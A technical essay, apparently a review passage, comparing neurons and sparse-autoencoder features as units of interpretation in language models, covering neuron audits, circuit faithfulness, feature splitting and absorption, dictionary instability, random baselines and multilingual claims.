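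To measure how selective such a neuron is, the team labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, much as the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags produced strongly negative activations. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the study, noticed that negative values before the ReLU often had a clear meaning too.

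The team also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, so the evidence isn't limited to hand-picked cases. They classed 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% as not yet interpretable. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. But CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons, often related ones, rather than by a neuron for each person. The Trump neuron helps to represent Pence, for example, so a researcher looking for Pence in particular would still need to find a direction across several neurons.

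### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a subset of a model's units that is enough to produce some behavior. If a network scatters each concept over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should need far more units than one made of features. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents", which calls for "are" and not "is". Some have a distracting second noun, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to be "does". The team ranked units by their effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept only the highest-ranked ones, set all the others to their average activation, and scored the result on 40 new pairs:

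faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m* is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the incorrect one, and "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 for the averaged model, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, and should be near zero.

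Circuits of about 200 neurons, as sparse as those made of autoencoder features, came close to perfect on both scores. Much of the improvement came from using real neurons instead of the MLP layer's mixed outputs, and the rest came from a better way of ranking them. The usual ranking method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging over many intermediate inputs. With this method, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference by switching to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that matches it on the given input.

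They also traced a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, much like the Kobe Bryant example in Claude 3 Sonnet. Small sets of neurons corresponded to separate steps, including city to state, and steering those sets changed the answer.

Another advantage of neurons is that a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. A dictionary rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of features often has to include the leftover error as a unit, and nobody can interpret that unit. The grammar result shows that few neurons matter for the task, but not that each of the 200 has a meaning. The sentences come from four English templates, and the dictionaries all come from one public collection with an expansion factor of 8. Wider dictionaries might produce smaller circuits.

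### One main job per pole

Cammarata makes the broadest claim about meaning, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

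Cammarata offers an alternative explanation for why neurons respond to several things, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one thing, then also responds to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". The letters and the phrase seem unrelated if we look only at the finished neuron, but its training history shows that "diy" connects them.

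Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition by checking whether a chain of related steps connects the concepts grouped in a neuron. A chain should always exist under recursive generalization and should be absent under superposition, where the grouping is arbitrary. However, a determined observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. The test would be more convincing with a control in which observers who don't know the true groupings also look for chains between randomly paired concepts.

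Cammarata has better-controlled evidence from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the cat-and-car neuron was found. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which again produced deep layers that were hard to interpret, and tracked the least interpretable neurons through training. These neurons began responding to related concepts, not to a collection of unrelated ones. Cammarata then made architectural changes that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

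If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, smaller networks should mix more. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they remained broadly legible at every size. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for mixing in this classifier. It applies only loosely to language models, which have many more concepts to represent than an image classifier with a fixed set of categories.

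Cammarata also withdraws an older piece of evidence. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

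The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on what the auditor counts as one thing and how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to anticipate the word "boat", which the automated tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata finds that closer inspection usually reveals a similar connection between activations that seem unrelated. That may well be true, but an auditor who rechecks only the failures will always push the figure up.

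### Testing descriptions on new text

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, stated the claim in a form that is easier to check. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first removed weak activations. On every pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Next they looked at how each neuron interacts with earlier and later parts of the model, and grouped similar interactions into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Finally, AI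 agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

| Test of a description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, as against random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate its strong activations token by token after removing the neuron | 73% of the restorable damage undone |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Activations above any in a 10-billion-token corpus |

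The simulation is the most demanding of these tests because it checks whether the description is good enough to replace the neuron inside the model. A vague description that only names the right topic should do poorly.

The 95% is a weaker result than it looks, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. Separating a passage about Colorado from one about Utah is harder than separating it from a recipe. False positives can also outnumber real activations when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and a judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would contain a real activation. Deciding whether neurons are easier to describe than features would require the same scores for a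 dictionary trained on the same model.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, but conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover. The defenders of the Golden Gate Bridge feature likewise played down weak activations because strong ones have the most effect. The same standard should apply to neurons, because a comparison that ignores weak activations for features but counts them against neurons will favour features whatever the model is like.

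The sparsity figure needs more qualification. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep on each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through each entire MLP layer. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons needed rises.

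| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Some of the increase in Gemma 3 comes from depth, since the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, but the count per layer also rises, from roughly 800 to 4,600. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token at one layer, although they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Larger models may use more concepts, so the rise doesn't show that their neurons are less meaningful. But even if each neuron is readable, the model as a whole isn't if explaining one token requires 286,000 of them.

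inneratom-ai also points out that the 92.2% covers only neurons in the experts that the router chose. The model has another expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons compete in one ranking, 12% are enough to stay within the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only some of the tokens and its neurons are never tested on the rest. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens by similarity with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less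 on what the token is, so the objection may not apply there. It also would not affect Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test that figure.

Another doubt concerns the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that explanations of neurons are useful only if they hold in unfamiliar situations, because that is where models behave unexpectedly. The proposed tests include gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get round a model's safety training. An agent's description of a neuron, if built from ordinary text, could be accurate on more ordinary text but miss a second function that appears only on unusual inputs.

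### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still do one thing, because the input changes only its activation, a single number that multiplies a fixed output vector *w*.

The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel can have the same activation for both subjects. If text about the program gives a gate reading of 3 and an input reading of −2, the activation is −5.7. A question about the Gospel can give the same two readings, because many different stream vectors have the same dot products with the neuron's gate and input vectors. In both cases the neuron adds −5.7*w* to the stream, and −*w* promotes "John". Listing the texts that activate the neuron shows two unrelated subjects, while examining its output shows one name, and both descriptions are correct.

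Shone and Dunlap therefore asked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, and estimated that this happens in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. To interpret output vectors, they used the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to reveal the concepts a model is ready to put into words. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the residual stream at a given layer, records how the final-layer vector changes, and averages over many prompts to get a matrix *J*. Multiplying a neuron's output vector *w* by *J*, and then by the matrix that converts final vectors into token scores, gives a list of the tokens that *w* makes more likely.

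They also raised and tested two other objections to neurons. The first was that a concept might take a different form in each layer, making neurons in different layers hard to relate. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

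The 1% figure counts cases, not neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single function. A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once. The J-lens also expresses every output in tokens, so it may reveal little about an output that later layers use for something other than choosing words.

Shone and Dunlap's finding is also in some tension with work on the same Llama model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, which splits single neurons into several "vocabulary channels" without running the model on any text. They observed that when a neuron encodes one coherent concept, its weights align strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. ROTATE searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that have this property, which would be unnecessary if most neurons' weights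 already had it. The two findings conflict outright only if the channels within a neuron are unrelated. If the channels are narrower parts of one theme, a neuron can contain several and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test.

Whether a neuron's inputs or outputs matter more depends on the purpose. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of talk about password cracking, because Bible study would also activate it. Its output matters more to someone who wants to know why the model said "John". Gerstner and Schütze criticise earlier studies for considering only inputs or only outputs, and classify gated neurons by how their input and output vectors relate. The 1% figure concerns outputs, so it doesn't overturn the 2023 and 2024 comparisons, which mostly concerned inputs. The "John" neuron would still count as polysemantic by the standard of those comparisons.

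Considering both what activates a neuron and what it contributes has practical value. In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons this way, with no further training. At spotting harmful text, these neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but they usually did worse than classifiers that had learned from labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The Claude 3 Sonnet study steered the model successfully with features but reported no steering with neurons, so it left open whether neurons could work too.

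### Neurons that respond in several languages

The best documented neurons that seem to cross languages come from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that represent a particular person, place or thing. For each of 200 popular entities they compared every neuron's activation on prompts about the entity with its activation on 399 general prompts, and gave the highest scores to neurons that were both strong and consistent:

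score = (mean activation)² / (spread across prompts)

Activations here are measured in standard deviations from the neuron's mean. A raw activation of 110 scores 50 for a neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, but only 20 if the standard deviation is 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the winning neurons were in the first six layers.

Interventions provided evidence that these neurons play a causal role in recall. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to about 12% of normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed above 99%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The team then replaced names in questions with "X", set the model's vector at that position to an average over entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was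 among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the team activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", and one neuron in the second layer ranked first for "Paris" in several languages. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons give access to an identity rather than a string of letters. The evidence across languages, however, is one worked example, and it is not a hard test because "Paris" has the same spelling in English, French, German and Portuguese. Only forms with other spellings or in other scripts test the claim. The effects were also weaker in other model families.

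The score also does not require a neuron to respond to only one entity. In the published list, Japan shares its neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The pairs are all related, as Cammarata would predict, but the search could easily have missed other functions of these neurons because it covered only the 200 entities and the general prompts.

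One illustration in Cammarata's essay hints at something similar. It groups the Japanese character 崎 with "-saki", "Miyazaki" and "Nausicaä", the title of a film by Hayao Miyazaki. This looks like the "iy" pattern again, here linking a character to its sound in Latin letters, then to a name and that person's work. But the illustration doesn't show how many neurons span two scripts.

Language also affects the 90% figure. Cammarata gives closely related idioms in two languages as an example where the number of jobs depends on who is counting. A neuron that responds to "kill two birds with one stone" and to the Chinese idiom with the same meaning would have one job if jobs are counted by meaning, which puts it in the 90%, but two if they are counted by wording, which puts it in the 7%. The J-lens leaves the same choice open, because an output vector that promotes "dog", "perro" and "狗" can be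 counted as promoting one concept or three words.

Researchers treat the Golden Gate Bridge feature as responding to one concept even though it is active on Greek, Korean and Russian text, and they count that as a strength. The same standard should apply to neurons. Some neurons that appear mixed would then count as multilingual, although the neuron that responds to Korean, academic citations and HTTP requests would still count as mixed.

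None of the headline results for neurons comes from a test across languages. The 90%, 95% and 1% figures don't show how many neurons respond to a concept wherever it appears and how many respond only to its English form. So far, the evidence that neurons are readable is much stronger than the evidence that they are multilingual. A systematic test would measure how a random sample of neurons responds to the same concepts in many languages and scripts, and compare the results with those for features from the same model.

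## The case that the dictionary shapes what it finds

Even a fair comparison of neurons with features from the same model would depend on which dictionary supplied the features. A model has one fixed set of neurons, but researchers can train any number of dictionaries on it, with different widths, sparsity levels, training texts and random starting points. A finding such as "one feature, many languages" may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model. On this view, models may still share some features across languages, but the number of shared features and their apparent reach could change with the dictionary while the model stays the same.

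### Width and feature splitting

The number of San Francisco features found in Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the dictionary. The 1M dictionary has one, the 4M dictionary has two and the 34M dictionary has eleven, though all three dictionaries come from the same layer of the model. Wider dictionaries also add concepts that narrower ones lack. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

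The split can follow any distinction that helps the autoencoder. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one feature covers words starting with a lowercase "l" and another covers those starting with a capital "L". They considered this split fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and label.

A multilingual feature could split by language in the same way. Suppose a model represents a French sentence about a bridge as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "bridge" and one for "French". A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, totaling 2. A single "bridge in French" feature, pointing halfway between the two, needs one activation of √2, about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the combined feature has the lower sparsity penalty.

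Combined features require a wider dictionary, though. For 1,000 concepts in 20 languages, separate features for concepts and languages require a width of 1,020, while combined features require 20,000. For the same model, the narrower dictionary would contain 1,000 multilingual features and the wider one would contain none. A count of shared features therefore means little without the width of the dictionary.

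Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, make the same point with colours and shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six separate features or nine combined ones, such as "blue square", and the sparsity penalty favours the nine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the opposite problem in dictionaries that are too narrow, which can merge correlated concepts into one feature. Researchers call this hedging.

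One test found little sign that real dictionaries split by language this way. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active at the end of each. On average, the features active on both versions made up 39% of those active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The pattern held when Karne changed the width of the dictionary. The average is reassuring, but it could stay the same even if some concepts split by language and others did not.

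### Absorption

Splitting replaces a broad feature with narrower ones. In absorption, the broad feature remains but stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues discovered this using spelling, because a word's first letter is easy to check. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to recognise each letter. Then they looked for features that also detected those letters.

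One feature in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses). But it was inactive on the word "short", which the model can spell and the probe classified correctly. A feature for that word was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but on this word it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

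Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on this contribution. Zeroing the "short" feature affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So the first-letter information was still in the activations, but the dictionary represented it with a feature that nobody would have labelled with a letter.

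The cause is the same as in the bridge example. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the autoencoder can reduce its total activation by replacing two activations of 1 with one of 1.41. To isolate the effect, the team built artificial data from four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. When the four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first feature stopped activating wherever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became the sum of the two. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) places this in a more general theory, in which dictionary learning stably recovers concepts that are sparse and independent, but concepts in a hierarchy are not independent.

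Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 0.35. The measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

The same thing could happen with languages. Suppose a model uses one "past tense" direction for English, Spanish, German and French. A "French past tense" feature could absorb it on French text, because every French past-tense verb is also a past-tense verb, but a plain "French" feature couldn't, because plenty of French text is not in the past tense. Once the dictionary has room for a "French past tense" feature, the general past-tense feature may stop activating on French. A researcher who saw the general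 feature activate on English, Spanish and German but not French might wrongly conclude that the model handles French tenses separately.

Karne found gaps of roughly this kind in features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described the content. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed it in reworded English. Absorption could cause such gaps, but so could a model that represents Serbian more weakly. The second seems more likely, because a dictionary of 16,384 features has little room for separate Serbian versions of many concepts. Karne also chose the features partly because they were active on English, which biases the comparison toward English, and treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. If a probe found the concept at full strength in the Serbian sentences and another feature supplied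 the concept's direction, the cause would be absorption rather than weaker representation.

### Rare languages and the frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be in the training text to get its own feature. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they counted how often its name occurred in a sample resembling the training text and checked whether the dictionary had a feature specifically for it. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had its own feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those still in use after training).

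The 34M dictionary has about 12 million live features, so its threshold for giving a concept its own feature is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is well above that. But if a language supplies 0.1% of the text and the concept is just as common within that language, the concept occurs there only once in 100 million tokens of the whole text, which is about eight times too rare. By the same rule, a separate feature for the concept in that language would require a dictionary with roughly 100 million live features.

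For a concept this common, the rule also gives the smallest share of the text at which a language would be likely to get its own version of the feature:

| Dictionary | Live features | Threshold frequency | Smallest language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 10% |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7% |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 0.8% |

Dictionaries may therefore miss separate features for rare languages. This is an inference from the threshold, since the frequency analysis did not compare languages.

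The threshold alone cannot make a feature multilingual. Suppose a model has separate directions for "bridge" in English and in a rare language. If the directions are perpendicular, the English feature won't respond to the rare language. But if their cosine similarity is 0.8, the English feature will pick up 80% of the rare-language signal and look multilingual. The part it misses is 36% of the signal's squared length, but it occurs so rarely that correcting it would hardly lower the training loss. The dictionary would show one shared feature where the model has two overlapping directions. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on average in all six languages shown, so there must be considerable overlap between languages, but this result does not show whether the overlap is complete.

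A feature for a whole language is much easier to learn than a feature for one concept in that language. A language with a 0.1% share supplies one token in 1,000, far above the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many language-specific features, mostly in the middle to late layers. Given the threshold, we would expect a dictionary to contain features for rare languages and for shared concepts, but few for a concept in a rare language, even if the model itself has all three.

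Experiments with artificial data also show a strong bias towards frequent concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 features each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered just 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The percentages may not carry over to real activations, which need not resemble randomly chosen directions, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing most of the rare concepts.

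However, a dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Similarly, a general bridge feature and a feature for Icelandic could together represent a bridge in Icelandic.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

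These problems would matter less if dictionaries converged on one list of features as they grew. Leask and colleagues tested whether features are "canonical" units, meaning they form a unique, complete list and can't be broken down further. They used eight dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

One test of completeness was to insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

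Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken down by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's components and picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

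If a feature that seems specific to one language, such as "French past tense", breaks down into "French" and "past tense", the model may use a shared representation of the past tense across languages even though the dictionary has no single feature for it. But the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so features in a large dictionary are not just sums of broader ones, and some of the unexplained variance could be specific to a language.

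Two dictionaries of the same width can differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features for an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 features for one in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

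Features that appeared in only one dictionary were harder to explain on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder trained from a different starting point might not have contained this feature, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports less discouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

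The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. This could happen if several concepts are crowded into a flat plane inside a larger space, and each run finds the plane but draws its axes at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, although they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. The result makes it less likely that unstable features are pure noise, but a label attached to any one of them still describes an axis that depends on the run.

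Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet used ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the most stable of these types, but they were 64 to 2,048 times as wide as the GPT-2 ones. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs falls as width grows, so neither result shows how many of Sonnet's multilingual features would reappear in a second run. Unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. If rare languages mostly activate such features, claims about those languages would be less reproducible than claims about English, but Gerasimov and colleagues did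 not compare languages.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Another way to find out what the dictionary contributes is to apply the same method to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions of it:

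- the model with its original random weights, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output) left in place

As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had no consistent vector. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model describe them, and tested how well each description identified the tokens that activated its feature. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. The control's features scored close to chance.

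Random models can score well because each token still has a consistent vector, which random layers largely preserve. A feature can then detect a single token, which is easy to describe. In a randomised Pythia-6.9B, for example, one feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Heap and colleagues separated such features from more abstract ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They claim that a high average score for descriptions is not evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real there.

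This objection is weaker for multilingual features than for most others. In a fully random model, the vectors for "bridge" and the Russian "мост" are unrelated, so a feature that detects one should respond to the other only by chance. A feature that responds to both is therefore evidence of something the model learned. A random model that keeps trained embeddings is a harder test, because those embeddings may already place translations near each other. Names spelled the same in several languages, such as "Paris", don't test this, because even a random model can use the same token for them.

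Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest, or allowed the decoder directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
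|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baseline with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some perpendicular direction learned from the model. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline could learn a good deal about the model. Korznikov and colleagues do show that the standard tests can't distinguish a well-aligned dictionary from a poorly aligned one, which matters for any claim that a feature is one of the model's own units.

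Stability across training runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better than automatic descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. Features that recur across runs on a trained model are therefore unlikely to come from the autoencoder alone. This doesn't answer the objection about width, because runs at the same width can all split or absorb a concept in the same way.

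### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders address splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) illustrates absorption with a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature had absorbed that case.

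The Matryoshka design removes the incentive for this by adding up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

*L* = Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

Here *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first *m* features. If the general female feature is among the first 300 and the "Lily" feature comes later, the smallest dictionary must reconstruct "Lily" without the specific feature, so the general one has to stay active. For the same reason, a general past-tense feature among the early features would have to cover French.

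On artificial data with a known hierarchy, a standard autoencoder showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true structure. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka version had much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. This is good evidence that absorption comes from the training objective and that researchers can reduce it.

For claims about languages, though, the remedy introduces its own bias. The Matryoshka design pushes early features to be broad, and a feature that covers ten languages is broader than one that covers a single language. Early features could therefore look multilingual partly because of the training objective. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the design does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. Matryoshka was also one of the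 three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

### Steering as a test

Steering shows that a feature's direction affects the model, but not that the model itself uses that direction. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Defenders of features can argue that this would be hard to explain if the feature were only a product of the autoencoder. But an imperfect copy of the model's own direction would have a similar effect. If a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction, setting the feature to ten times its maximum pushes the model along the direction by five times that maximum. Random baselines scored 0.73 on knowledge editing, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders, which suggests that the problem is not only theoretical.

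Researchers could learn more about splitting from steering if they compared the narrower features with one another. If "bridge in French" and "bridge in English" are separate units of the model, changing one should have effects that changing the other does not. If they are two parts of one unit, changing either should affect what the model says about bridges in both languages, apart from the choice of language itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls for this kind of causal test on an apostrophe feature that had split by context, and reports finding no study that established distinct roles for the parts.

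### Checks for multilingual and multimodal claims

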